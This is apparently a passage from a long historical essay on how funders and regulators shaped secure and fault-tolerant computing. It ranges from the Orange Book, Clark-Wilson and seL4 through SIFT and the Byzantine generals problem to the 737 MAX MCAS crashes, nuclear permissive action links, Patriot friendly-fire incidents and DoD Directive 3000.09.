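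Government buyers caused much of the problem by writing strong security requirements into their requests for proposals and then waiving them. Products that had spent years in evaluation were more expensive and less modern than their rivals, so few agencies bought them, and the low sales made later evaluated products even more expensive. The office that wrote the standard did not control the budgets of the offices that bought computers.

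The NSA's centre responded by setting a lower target. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The policy succeeded, mainly because manufacturers submitted their standard operating systems for evaluation and government customers could hardly buy one without a rating. The number of evaluations rose from three in 1989 to 17 in 1994.

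### Objections to the military model

In 1985, John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory challenged the Basic Security Theorem with an imaginary computer, System Z, that responds to any request by moving every user and every file to the lowest level. With only one level in use, nobody can read up or write down, so every state is secure by the theorem's definition, yet an uncleared user can read everything. The definition applies to each state separately, but the harm comes from the change between states. A rule that labels must not change while the system is running would exclude System Z. Whether the lack of such a rule was a flaw in the model or a choice left to the designer remains disputed. Either way, System Z shows that a correctly proved property can mean something different from what the sponsor thinks it means.

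A more practical objection came from the same laboratory's Military Message Experiment, a trial of email for classified messages. The Bell–LaPadula model forbids writing down, so someone who has just read a Secret message cannot send an Unclassified reply. Users had to do this constantly, and the experimenters found a system built on the model almost unusable. Exempting trusted subjects from the rule made such systems workable, but every exemption weakened the claim that the mathematics guaranteed security. These complaints came from inside the armed forces, so the model suited some military work poorly as well as civilian work.

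Lipner judges that the programme's negatives appear to outweigh its positives, because it diverted researchers into formal models and manufacturers into documents that nobody used. He regards the effort to create a rich supply of high-assurance systems as a failure. He sees a stronger case that the programme raised the minimum level of security, since most major manufacturers sought C2 ratings, and logins, access controls and security logs are now common. But he calls it an open question whether manufacturers would have added these features anyway. The timing of the ratings does not settle the matter, because similar features would have helped any company with a shared computer.

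There is also little sign that the ratings predicted how well a product would withstand attack. When independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, products that had passed evaluation did no better than others. In 2014 the American successor to the Orange Book scheme stopped broad evaluations of operating systems because the benefit did not justify the cost.

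### Clark and Wilson's alternative

Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, drew on two practices that businesses had used to prevent fraud before computers, the well-formed transaction and separation of duty. In a well-formed transaction, people can change data only through a procedure that keeps the records consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk who records a payment must make two entries that balance. Under separation of duty, no one person carries out every step of a process that moves money or goods.

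They turned these practices into nine rules. Four are enforcement rules, which the computer applies:

- Only approved programs may change protected data, and each program may change only the data listed for it.
- Each user may run only particular programs on particular data.
- The system checks the identity of everyone who tries to run such a program.
- Only the person who approves programs may change these lists, and that person may not run the programs.

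The other five are certification rules, which people such as auditors have to check:

- A checking procedure correctly establishes whether the data are in a valid state.
- Every approved program takes valid data to valid data.
- The lists of who may run what separate the duties properly.
- Every program writes enough to a permanent log for someone to reconstruct what happened.
- A program that accepts outside input, such as a typed invoice, either turns it into valid data or rejects it.

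Suppose a purchasing clerk wants to steal $90,000. The clerk orders 100 nonexistent laptops from a friend's company, records that they have arrived, enters the friend's invoice, and approves payment.

On a system that applies only the Bell–LaPadula rules, the order, delivery record, invoice and payment would probably all carry the same label, such as "company confidential", and the clerk would have clearance for that level. The rules forbid reading above one's level and writing below it, so the computer would allow every step. It would be working as intended, since no information would have reached anyone without clearance. The rules would not even stop an uncleared outsider from adding false entries to a Top Secret ledger, because they allow writing to a higher level.

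Under Clark and Wilson's rules, the computer lets the clerk run the program that creates orders but not the one that records deliveries, which a warehouse employee runs. A third employee enters invoices, and a fourth runs the payment program, which pays only when an order, a delivery and an invoice match. If the clerk uses a colleague's password to record a false delivery, the log will list laptops that are not in the warehouse, and the next stock check should reveal the discrepancy.

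Under Clark and Wilson's scheme, the clerk can still commit the fraud with a friend in the warehouse, though businesses make this harder by rotating staff among jobs. The scheme also depends heavily on people, who must judge whether a payment program can be trusted and which duties to separate. Bell and LaPadula's rule applied automatically to every program, whereas Clark and Wilson gave auditors a list of things to check in each one.

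Comparing security for classified files with security for business accounts is one of the better ways to test the effect of a sponsor. Military and commercial clients used the same technology in nearly the same decade but wanted different rules. They also faced different dangers. A spy can do great harm without changing any files, while most thieves have to change something. Bookkeepers were separating duties long before anyone funded computer security, so the Defense Department did not create the difference in needs. The department also paid some attention to integrity. Kenneth Biba at MITRE produced a well-known integrity model for the Air Force in the 1970s, and SRI included a similar one in its operating system.

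Funding did, however, determine which need received a formal model, a verification industry, an evaluation centre and a mandatory standard. According to Lipner, it was clear by 1990 that commercial customers did not require mandatory controls and would not use them. Banks that wanted a rated product had to choose from a scale designed for classified files, on which ratings above C2 added labels they did not need.

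### Proof down to the code: seL4

In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed the main proof for seL4, the first general-purpose operating system kernel with a proof down to its source code. Most of NICTA's money came from a different sponsor, Australia's federal government, which paid through its communications department and its civilian research council.

Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that their kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went on the kernel itself and the rest on tools and libraries for later use. At 220 working days a year, that is between 2 and 4 lines per person per day, depending on whether the tools and libraries are counted. Specialists using Gypsy in the 1980s managed 2 to 6. The comparison is rough, because the programs and the proofs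 differed, but it suggests that the breakthrough did not come from faster proving. The Australians kept their kernel to about a sixth of the size of Digital's, designed it with the proof in mind, and had a patient funder.

The seL4 kernel also avoids a problem that had worried the SRI team, that a security kernel would be tied to one security policy. In seL4, a program can use something only if it holds a "capability", a token that the kernel controls, and each system's designer decides which programs get which tokens. Further proofs in 2011 and 2013 showed that, in a suitably configured system, the kernel enforces both integrity and confidentiality. These proofs rest on stated assumptions, including that the hardware works correctly, and the confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels.

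Later funding was less steady. NICTA became part of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which disbanded the seL4 group in 2021 as it shifted more of its computing research to AI. Some members continued at the University of New South Wales and others formed a company. A non-profit foundation, which several companies joined in 2020, now looks after the kernel.

### The helicopter test

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the best-known test of seL4 in use through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. It started the programme partly because academic researchers had recently shown that they could remotely take over a car's brakes and other controls. The programme's teams built software for drones and other vehicles and hired a "red team" to attack it. The test vehicles included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter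 that could fly itself.

The engineers put seL4 underneath the software on the helicopter's mission computer and moved older parts, including a complete Linux operating system, into separate compartments instead of replacing everything. Anderson's panel had listed something similar in 1972, a kernel that would give each user a separate "virtual machine" with its own operating system. In the first test, in the summer of 2015, the attackers started with control of the compartment that ran the camera and spent six weeks trying to reach the flight controls without success, Kevin Hartnett reported in *Quanta Magazine* in 2016.

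*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) describes the second test, which took place in the air. In February 2017 a helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Arizona with a safety pilot who did not touch the controls. During the flight, hostile camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft completed its flight safely.

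A failed attack still proves as little as it did when Anderson's panel criticised tiger teams, but the helicopter's engineers also had a proof that the kernel kept the compartments apart. The proof did not cover most of the code on board, and it could not show that the engineers had given the right tokens to the right programs. The tests mainly gave some evidence about whether they had assigned the tokens correctly.

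The property DARPA asked for had changed as well. In the 1970s the Defense Department's main fear was that a hostile program would leak a file. In HACMS it was that a hostile program would take control of an aircraft, which is a failure of integrity. Because a sponsor's concerns can change, its identity is not enough to predict which property it will fund.

Companies have since paid for proofs of their own chips and software without defence contracts. DARPA has continued with Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, a programme on designing secure systems from the start, and since 2024 with PROVERS, which aims to let ordinary engineers keep proofs up to date as they change the software. That would answer Neumann's complaint that a system has changed by the time anyone finishes proving it. A PROVERS team led by Collins Aerospace is building on seL4.

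## Flight computers: NASA's fault tolerance and Boeing's single sensor

DARPA's helicopter had to survive an attacker, but a flight computer can also fail because a chip overheats or a wire works loose. In the 1970s NASA, the US civil space and aeronautics agency, paid SRI to design a computer that would keep an airliner flying through such failures. SRI, a Californian institute, was also trying to build a provably secure operating system with NSA money. Some forty years later Boeing spent its own money on the 737 MAX, an airliner whose software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates both kinds of American airliner, so comparing the two cases may help to separate the funder's influence from the regulator's.

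### A computer that the crew could not do without

Airliners of the 1970s already used computers for navigation and parts of flight control, but if one failed, the crew could take over its job or do without it. NASA's Aircraft Energy Efficiency programme was studying aircraft that would not be able to fly safely without their computers. An ordinary airliner tends to return to level flight after a gust, but this stability adds drag and so uses more fuel. Designers could give up much of it if a computer made constant small corrections. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who worked on the project at SRI, linked it to the oil embargo against the United States. In the lecture slides *From Byzantine Generals to Hackers*, Lamport wrote that "the wings fall off" if the computer stops for 20 milliseconds.

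The computer therefore had to be about as reliable as the rest of the aircraft. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) gives the "frequently quoted" requirement as a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour during a ten-hour flight. NASA's *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985) gives one in a billion for the whole ten hours, which is ten times stricter. Lamport's slides also give the stricter figure, but attribute it to the FAA. NASA seems to have adopted a number that was already circulating among aviation engineers and regulators.

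### Why testing could not settle it

Ricky Butler, who monitored the SIFT contract for NASA, later worked with George Finelli to calculate how long it would take to demonstrate such a rate by testing. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. The expected length of a test is that average multiplied by the number of failures the testers want to see and divided by the number of units they run. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they calculated that a single unit would have to run for about 1.14 million years to produce one failure. Ten units would need 114,000 years, and 10,000 units would need 114 years. One failure is very weak statistical evidence, so a proper test would take longer.

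They considered whether engineers could instead fix errors as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. Finding the 23rd error would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining error causes failures less often than the last. The figures for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

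They also could not justify having separate teams write several versions of the program and letting the versions vote. The reliability calculation works only if the versions fail independently, and nobody can verify that at such low failure rates without the same impossible test.

By 1978, SRI's engineers had concluded that testing, the usual method, could not show that SIFT met its reliability requirement, and that they would have to prove it mathematically. The sponsor had set that requirement before the engineers designed the system, and Wensley and colleagues wrote that the need for proof had been "a major influence" on the design. NASA's formal methods group at the Langley Research Center was still making the same argument years later, writing that because nobody can measure reliability at that level, "we have no choice" but to use formal methods.

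### Voting among cheap computers

SRI designed SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance) and wrote its software, while Bendix, an avionics manufacturer, built the hardware from processors it already made. The machine had five to eight identical processors, each with its own memory.

At least three processors ran each critical task. A processor that needed a result from an earlier step fetched every copy and used the value on which at least two of the three agreed. Each processor could read the others' memories but write only to its own, so a broken processor could produce wrong data without damaging data in the others. The software logged every disagreement. A supervising program, which ran in several copies whose results were also voted on, used the log to identify the faulty unit and gave its tasks to the others.

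The team estimated that a main processor would fail about once in 10,000 hours, or roughly one chance in a thousand on a ten-hour flight. With only three processors and no replacements, two failures would eliminate the majority. That would happen on about three flights in a million, which is hundreds or thousands of times more often than the target allowed, depending on which version of the target is used. A system of five processors that can take over one another's work would fail only after four of them had failed, on about five flights in a trillion.

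The dangerous period is between a failure and the reassignment of tasks. The team pessimistically assumed that a second failure during that period would bring down the whole system. By the same rough arithmetic, reassignment has to take less than about two seconds to meet the stricter target.

Voting protects against hardware that breaks at random, one unit at a time. If a program contains a mistake, every processor running it produces the same wrong answer, and voting does not catch the error. SRI therefore also set out to prove the software correct.

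### Three clocks are not enough

The processors could vote only if they were working on the same step, so their clocks had to agree to within about 50 millionths of a second over a ten-hour flight. No affordable clock was accurate enough on its own, so the processors had to correct one another's clocks. In the traditional method, each of three clocks read the other two and reset itself to the middle value.

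This method can fail when a broken clock gives different readings to the other two. Suppose clock A reads 120 and clock B reads 100, in some small unit, and both are working. The third clock, C, is broken, and A reads it as 130 while B reads it as 90. A's readings are 100, 120 and 130, so it keeps its own value, 120, which is in the middle. B's readings are 90, 100 and 120, so it also keeps its own value. Neither clock corrects itself, and they drift apart until the system fails. Even without malice, a weak electrical pulse and slight differences between the circuits that detect it could produce the two readings of C.

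Most engineers would have thought a broken part too unlikely to send different information to different neighbours for the possibility to be worth handling, and Lamport considered that attitude good enough for a bank's computer. SIFT's reliability target was too strict for that. The team could ignore a failure only if they could show that it was sufficiently rare, "regardless of how implausible that condition may seem", so they had to assume that a broken part might do anything.

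Agreement about clocks is one instance of a general problem. Suppose computer P has read a sensor and must pass its conclusion, "climb" or "dive", to computers Q and R. Two conditions must hold. All working receivers must settle on the same value, and if P is working, it must be the value that P sent. Consider two situations:

- P is working and sends "climb" to both. R is broken, and reports to Q that P sent "dive". Since P is working, Q has to settle on "climb".
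- P is broken and sends "climb" to Q but "dive" to R. R is working, and correctly reports to Q that P sent "dive".

Q receives the same messages in both situations, so it must settle on "climb" in both. But in the second situation, R has received "dive" from P and a report of "climb" from Q. As far as R can tell, P is working and Q is broken, so R must settle on "dive". The two working computers now disagree. Further messages do not help, since the broken computer can keep its false messages consistent. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that no method works for three computers, even with an unlimited number of exchanges.

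A fourth computer, S, solves the problem. P sends its value to Q, R and S. Each of these relays what it received to the other two, then takes the majority of its three values. If P is working and S is broken, Q has "climb" from P, "climb" through R and perhaps "dive" through S, so it takes "climb", and so does R. If P is broken, it might send "climb" to Q and R and "dive" to S. The other three are then working and relay accurately, so each has two climbs and a dive, and they agree. If a broken P sends three different values, there is no majority, and all three use a default value that the designers chose.

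The same reasoning gives the general rule. If a method let 3m computers tolerate m faulty ones, three real computers could each simulate m of them. A fault in one real computer would affect at most m simulated ones, which the method could tolerate. Three real computers could then tolerate one fault, which is impossible. The minimum is therefore 3m + 1 computers, or four for one fault, seven for two and ten for three. Pease and colleagues' procedure also needs m + 1 rounds of messages.

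If each sender attaches a code that only it can produce, a broken computer can still send contradictory values of its own or refuse to relay messages, but it cannot alter what others sent without detection. Agreement then becomes possible with any number of machines. Pease and colleagues noted that protecting against random faults, unlike malicious ones, does not require serious cryptography.

Lamport invented the problem's famous name for publicity. He thought another puzzle, about philosophers sharing a table, had received more attention than it deserved because it was told as a story, so he wrote a story for this problem too. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), describes generals camped around a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack, though some of them are traitors. The generals were Albanian in an earlier version, until a colleague, Jack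 Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object.

Lamport and colleagues acknowledged support from NASA, the Ballistic Missile Defense Systems Command and the Army Research Office. The dates suggest that the problem came from NASA's work rather than from missile defence, although two of the three sponsors were military. The 1978 paper already contained the three-clock failure and a remedy with four clocks, and it acknowledges only a NASA contract. NASA had asked for a very low failure rate, not a theory of disagreement among computers, but its contractors discovered that they had to deal with such disagreement to achieve that rate. This is consistent with Kevles's account of scientists shaping their sponsors' wishes.

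### NASA reviews the proof

SRI delivered an experimental SIFT to NASA in 1982. In July 1983, NASA brought about 20 researchers to Atlanta for two days to assess SRI's proof, deliberately inviting both supporters and sceptics of formal verification. The group included J Strother Moore, who had criticised design proofs in the computer security debate and had worked on parts of the SIFT proof.

SRI had produced a computer-checked proof that if SIFT was in a safe state, it would run its scheduled tasks, give them correct inputs, and hide the effects of a broken processor. The proof mainly covered the design, using a series of increasingly detailed descriptions of the system. SRI had also verified some program code, but it was a cleaned-up version, not the code that ran on NASA's machine.

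SRI had still not verified the code that reassigned tasks after a failure, the code that synchronised the clocks, or the message exchange that solved the Byzantine generals problem. Nobody had proved anything about the compiler, the machine-language parts of the software, or whether tasks would finish on time. SRI had also not connected the proof to the reliability calculation, so the proof could not support the one-in-a-billion figure that had justified the effort.

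Several reviewers had expected much more, because SRI staff had written that the proof was "completed all the way from the most abstract specification to the PASCAL program". The panel agreed that SRI's claims had been "strongly misleading", often through omission. The reviewers spent so much of the meeting establishing what SRI had done that they never properly discussed the role of proof in certifying aircraft. They found errors in three of the basic definitions that SRI's proof relied on. The panel needed a day and a half to understand the top-level specification, which SRI had presented as short enough for people to check by eye.

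SRI replied that the project's purpose was to advance verification as a science, not to certify a particular machine. The work had also uncovered four design faults that would have kept SIFT from tolerating a failure in special circumstances. Even after finding them, SRI's staff could not think of a test that would have exposed them. This was SRI's own assessment, but NASA's report also records that the verification led to important design changes.

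Some reviewers suspected that the need to prove SIFT correct had also made it worse to use. The 1978 design let the system assign tasks to processors as it ran, but the delivered version required programmers to write fixed schedules in advance for every combination of working and broken processors. SRI denied that proof imposed such constraints. Whatever the cause, *An assessment of the real-time application capabilities of the SIFT computer system* describes the machine as a significant achievement with an "unusual and restrictive interface".

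NASA kept funding the work, and Moser, Melliar-Smith and Schwartz (1987) reported proofs that some assumptions in the reliability calculation followed from SIFT's detailed design. This closed part of the gap that had troubled the reviewers. Other sponsors had paid for many of the tools used on NASA's problem. The proofs used a verification system that SRI had built for the NSA's computer security centre, and earlier tools in the project had drawn on money from the Air Force, the Navy and the National Science Foundation.

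### The 737 MAX and its nose-down software

Boeing also designed the 737 MAX to burn less fuel, but did so by fitting larger engines to an airframe the FAA had first certified in 1967. The new engines sat further forward and higher, and at steep angles they tended to push the nose up further. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would handle like the previous model.

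MCAS depended on a small vane on the side of the fuselage that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the reading was too high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected this and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again a few seconds later. Boeing's first version moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speed.

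The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. SIFT's engineers would have wanted at least three readings, since two that disagree do not show which is wrong, and the kind of airliner NASA was studying could not fly without its computer. A crew could fly a MAX without MCAS, so two readings would have been enough, and the software could have stopped when they disagreed.

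The fullest American account of the crashes is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, drawing on the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident reports. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a refurbished sensor that a mechanic had just installed on its left side. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the cut-off switches.

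Another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began to give false readings just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing 157.

### What pilots did not know, and what that was worth

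The Lion Air pilots had probably never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual and the training course with the FAA's agreement. One of Boeing's senior technical pilots had asked the agency in 2016 to accept the omission, and the officials who decided on training did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. Boeing had also rejected a cockpit light for MCAS failures. A separate warning that the two sensors disagreed worked only for airlines that had bought an optional display, although Boeing had meant the warning to be standard.

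Boeing had a commercial reason to say little. From the start, one of the programme's objectives was to let pilots who already flew the 737 move to the MAX after a short computer course, known as Level B training, without simulator sessions. Those sessions take pilots off the schedule, and few MAX simulators existed. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, one of its largest customers, a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required them. A new system that pilots had to learn about would have threatened the objective of avoiding simulator training.

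Not all airlines wanted less training. Lion Air considered simulator sessions for its pilots in 2017, but Boeing staff talked it out of the idea. Lion Air was paying for the aircraft and was prepared to pay for more protection, but Boeing feared that one airline's decision would influence other airlines and their regulators.

Boeing said it had followed the rules, and the FAA agreed that the certification complied with its regulations. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would treat a false MCAS activation like any other runaway stabiliser, a failure for which they already had a checklist, and would respond within a few seconds. Boeing's managers later admitted mistakes but maintained that this assumption about pilots was standard in the industry. In January 2020, Boeing recommended simulator training.

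The checklist worked on the flight to Jakarta, which gives Boeing's account some support, but it worked because an extra pilot had time to think while two others struggled with the controls. The Ethiopian crew also used the cut-off switches, but then could not move the stabiliser by hand and appear to have restored the power. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had never tested how crews would react to a false activation along with all the other alarms that a broken sensor sets off.

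Investigators still disagree about how much weight to give the pilots' actions. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the American and French accident agencies agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had neglected the crew's handling of speed and trim. The committee rejected the defence that the aircraft complied with the rules, reasoning that if a compliant model could crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault.

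### Who paid for failure, and who wrote the requirement

SIFT never carried passengers, so its failure would not have killed anyone. NASA had no aircraft to sell and lost little if the machine was late or awkward to program, so it could take a one-in-a-billion requirement literally. The project's shortcomings mainly hurt SRI's reputation.

On the MAX, the people who would die in a failure had no part in deciding how many sensors MCAS should use. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, put Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars, far more than any saving on training. But the losses came later, while the savings were certain and immediate. The prospect of liability probably had little effect beforehand, because Boeing's managers were relying on an analysis that assumed pilots would cope.

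This contrast between a public sponsor and a commercial one is partly a contrast between an experiment and a product. The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, offers a fairer comparison. It sends its pilots' commands through computers. It has three main flight computers, each with three different processors, and its engineers designed for Byzantine faults. Boeing paid for the 777, and the FAA certified it. The same kind of payer and the same regulator therefore produced a fault-tolerant design like SIFT and, two decades later, a system that relied on one vane.

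The difference came from how Boeing classified the danger. FAA rules require that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable, which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour, and that no single fault can cause it. Nobody doubted that losing the 777's flight computers would be catastrophic. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly. The rules allowed a much higher probability for a "major" failure, and one sensor was enough. The strict requirement that had forced SRI to consider broken clocks was still in force, but it did not apply to MCAS under Boeing's classification.

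Like the 737 MAX, the KC-46 tanker that Boeing builds for the US Air Force has a system called MCAS. The Air Force said in 2019 that the tanker's version compares two sensors and gives priority to the pilot's commands. This is some evidence that the customer influenced the design, since Boeing made both aircraft for different customers. But the tanker is a different aircraft, and the Air Force's statement did not establish whether its officials had asked for the second sensor or Boeing's engineers had chosen it.

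The FAA could have corrected Boeing's classification, and the committee blamed its failure to do so on "regulatory capture", meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to supervise. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf but answered to Boeing's managers. Had the agency's own staff examined the stronger version of MCAS closely, they might well have demanded a second sensor, an entry in the manual and simulator training. But the FAA did not suggest leaving any of these out, and the pressure to keep attention off MCAS came from what Boeing had promised its customers.

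The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts itself off if they disagree, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot overpower the pilot. Pilots must train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had tried to avoid. The committee had also called for "a more aggressive certification and oversight structure", according to AVweb's *House Committee Faults Boeing, FAA For MAX Crashes*. Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilot. It also requires the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and it ordered an expert review of designers' assumptions about pilots. In August 2024 the FAA also tightened its rules on safety analysis,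 particularly for hidden faults that become dangerous when something else fails.

The 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking cockpit alarms, which the 737 lacks. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, and it lobbied for an exemption. Congress granted one on the condition that the MAX fleet receive an additional source of angle-of-attack data.

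## Human control of weapons: nuclear locks, Patriot and AI contracts

The 737 MAX crews had to fight software that acted without their orders. Armed forces worry about that too, but they also worry that a weapon will carry out an order from someone who had no right to give it. Control of a weapon therefore also depends on who is authorized to give the orders. Generals, presidents, members of Congress and, recently, an AI company have all claimed a say in who that should be.

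### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always explode when someone authorized to use it gives the order, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma", because many measures that serve one demand weaken the other.

Suppose a bomb's firing circuit has a single switch. In this invented example, the switch fails to close one time in a thousand when ordered, and closes by mistake one time in a thousand. Engineers could add an identical second switch so that the current has to pass through both. If the switches fail independently, the chance that both close by mistake is one in a million. But either switch can now stop the bomb from working, so it fails to explode on about two orders in a thousand. Wiring the switches side by side, so that either one is enough, swaps the two figures. Better switches would improve both, but with any given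 switch the designer has to decide which failure is worse.

Soldiers and civilians tended to worry about different risks. A commander who expected to lose half the bombers on the way to the target did not want a jammed lock to disable a weapon that got through. Civilian officials thought more about theft, a coup in an allied country, or an officer starting a war alone.

### Locks that the armed forces had not asked for

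By 1960 the United States had sent large numbers of nuclear weapons to NATO forces in Europe, and allied aircraft stood ready to carry some of them. The weapons officially remained in American custody. That December, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew later remembered seeing American bombs on German aircraft, guarded by one young American sentry with a rifle.

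The committee pressed the new Kennedy administration to act. It was unusually well placed to do so because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Defense Department to keep it fully informed. But James Ramey, who had run the committee's staff, complained in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the department's procedures provided for reports only on "significant" matters. Meanwhile, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, had developed a switch that kept a weapon from arming until someone entered a code.

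President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the options in May 1962, and Kennedy chose one a week later. His order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether held by American or allied forces. If Kennedy had feared only that an ally might seize a bomb, he could have left out the American units. The order also noted that the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, would need extra money for the locks. The armed forces, which would operate the locks, had neither asked nor paid for them.

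A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon or its controls that keeps the arming circuit open until someone enters a code. Senior commanders hold the codes and send them with the order to fire, so a crew cannot use a bomb on its own. The earliest model took a single four-digit code. If nothing limited the number of attempts, a thief trying one code every ten seconds would have run through all 10,000 in about 28 hours, so the lock mostly gave American troops time to recover a stolen bomb. Later models used longer codes and disabled themselves after a few wrong ones.

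Commanders objected that a lock might fail or that the code might not arrive in time. In March 1963 the government gave the lock project the highest national priority, according to the President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, and the locks reached Europe over the next few years. Elsewhere the services resisted locks for longer. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the Air Force's long-range missiles until a feasibility study was finished. Minuteman eventually got a coded device. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the code at eight zeros until 1977 so that it could not delay a launch, though the Air Force denied this in 2014. The Navy carried submarine missiles without such locks throughout the Cold War, arguing that a code might never reach a submerged submarine and that a launch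 already needed several officers to cooperate.

The locks went first to the weapons that civilians worried about most and spread slowly where a military service could resist, which is good evidence that the pressure came from outside the armed forces. The dangers also differed, since a bomb on a foreign airfield is much easier to seize than one on a submarine. Sandia's engineers had a working idea before the president asked for one, which seems to fit Kevles's account of Cold War science better than Forman's.

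### Patriot: a crew that could say no

Patriot is the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. The target of a ballistic missile has a few minutes' warning at best, and the Army expected many missiles to arrive at once, so it bought a system that could operate mostly on its own. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, described its two modes in a paper for the think tank CNAS (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system advises and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it picks targets and fires on them with little supervision, and the crew's main means of control is to stop it.

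During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, which the system classified as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, from Fox News, reports that a Patriot radar later tracked an American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar. The second aircraft shot down was a US Navy F/A-18, which Patriot mistook for a ballistic missile. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, a commander ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired.

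The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that 18% of Patriot's engagements were friendly fire. This is consistent with eleven targets, of which two were friendly aircraft and nine were Iraqi missiles.

The Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon's panel of outside advisers, called Patriot a substantial success but found that crews used it in a "largely automatic" way, which suited a heavy missile attack. Iraq fired only a few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot batteries. The batteries therefore had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, and even a very low error rate was likely to kill somebody. The Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

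The equipment meant to identify friendly aircraft had also performed badly. Exercises had already shown this, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Board as "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. According to the Army's own briefing, covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for twelve years mainly against ballistic missiles, and their skill at tracking everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

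Patriot crews had the formal power to override the system but little basis for doing so, because their displays did not show why the software had classified an aircraft as a missile. DARPA later funded research on this problem under the name explainable AI.

The Army's priorities probably contributed. It paid for Patriot to protect its troops from missiles, and it probably funded missile interception more generously than the protection of friendly aircraft because it had seen missiles kill its soldiers, most recently in the Gulf War of 1991. The dead airmen belonged to the Royal Air Force and the US Navy, but indifference to other services is a less likely explanation. Patriot's designers had wanted the system to recognise friendly aircraft, and no service gains from shooting down its allies.

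### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued its first general policy on weapons that choose their own targets, and it revised the policy in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is usually known by its number, 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Since 2012 the policy has required designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

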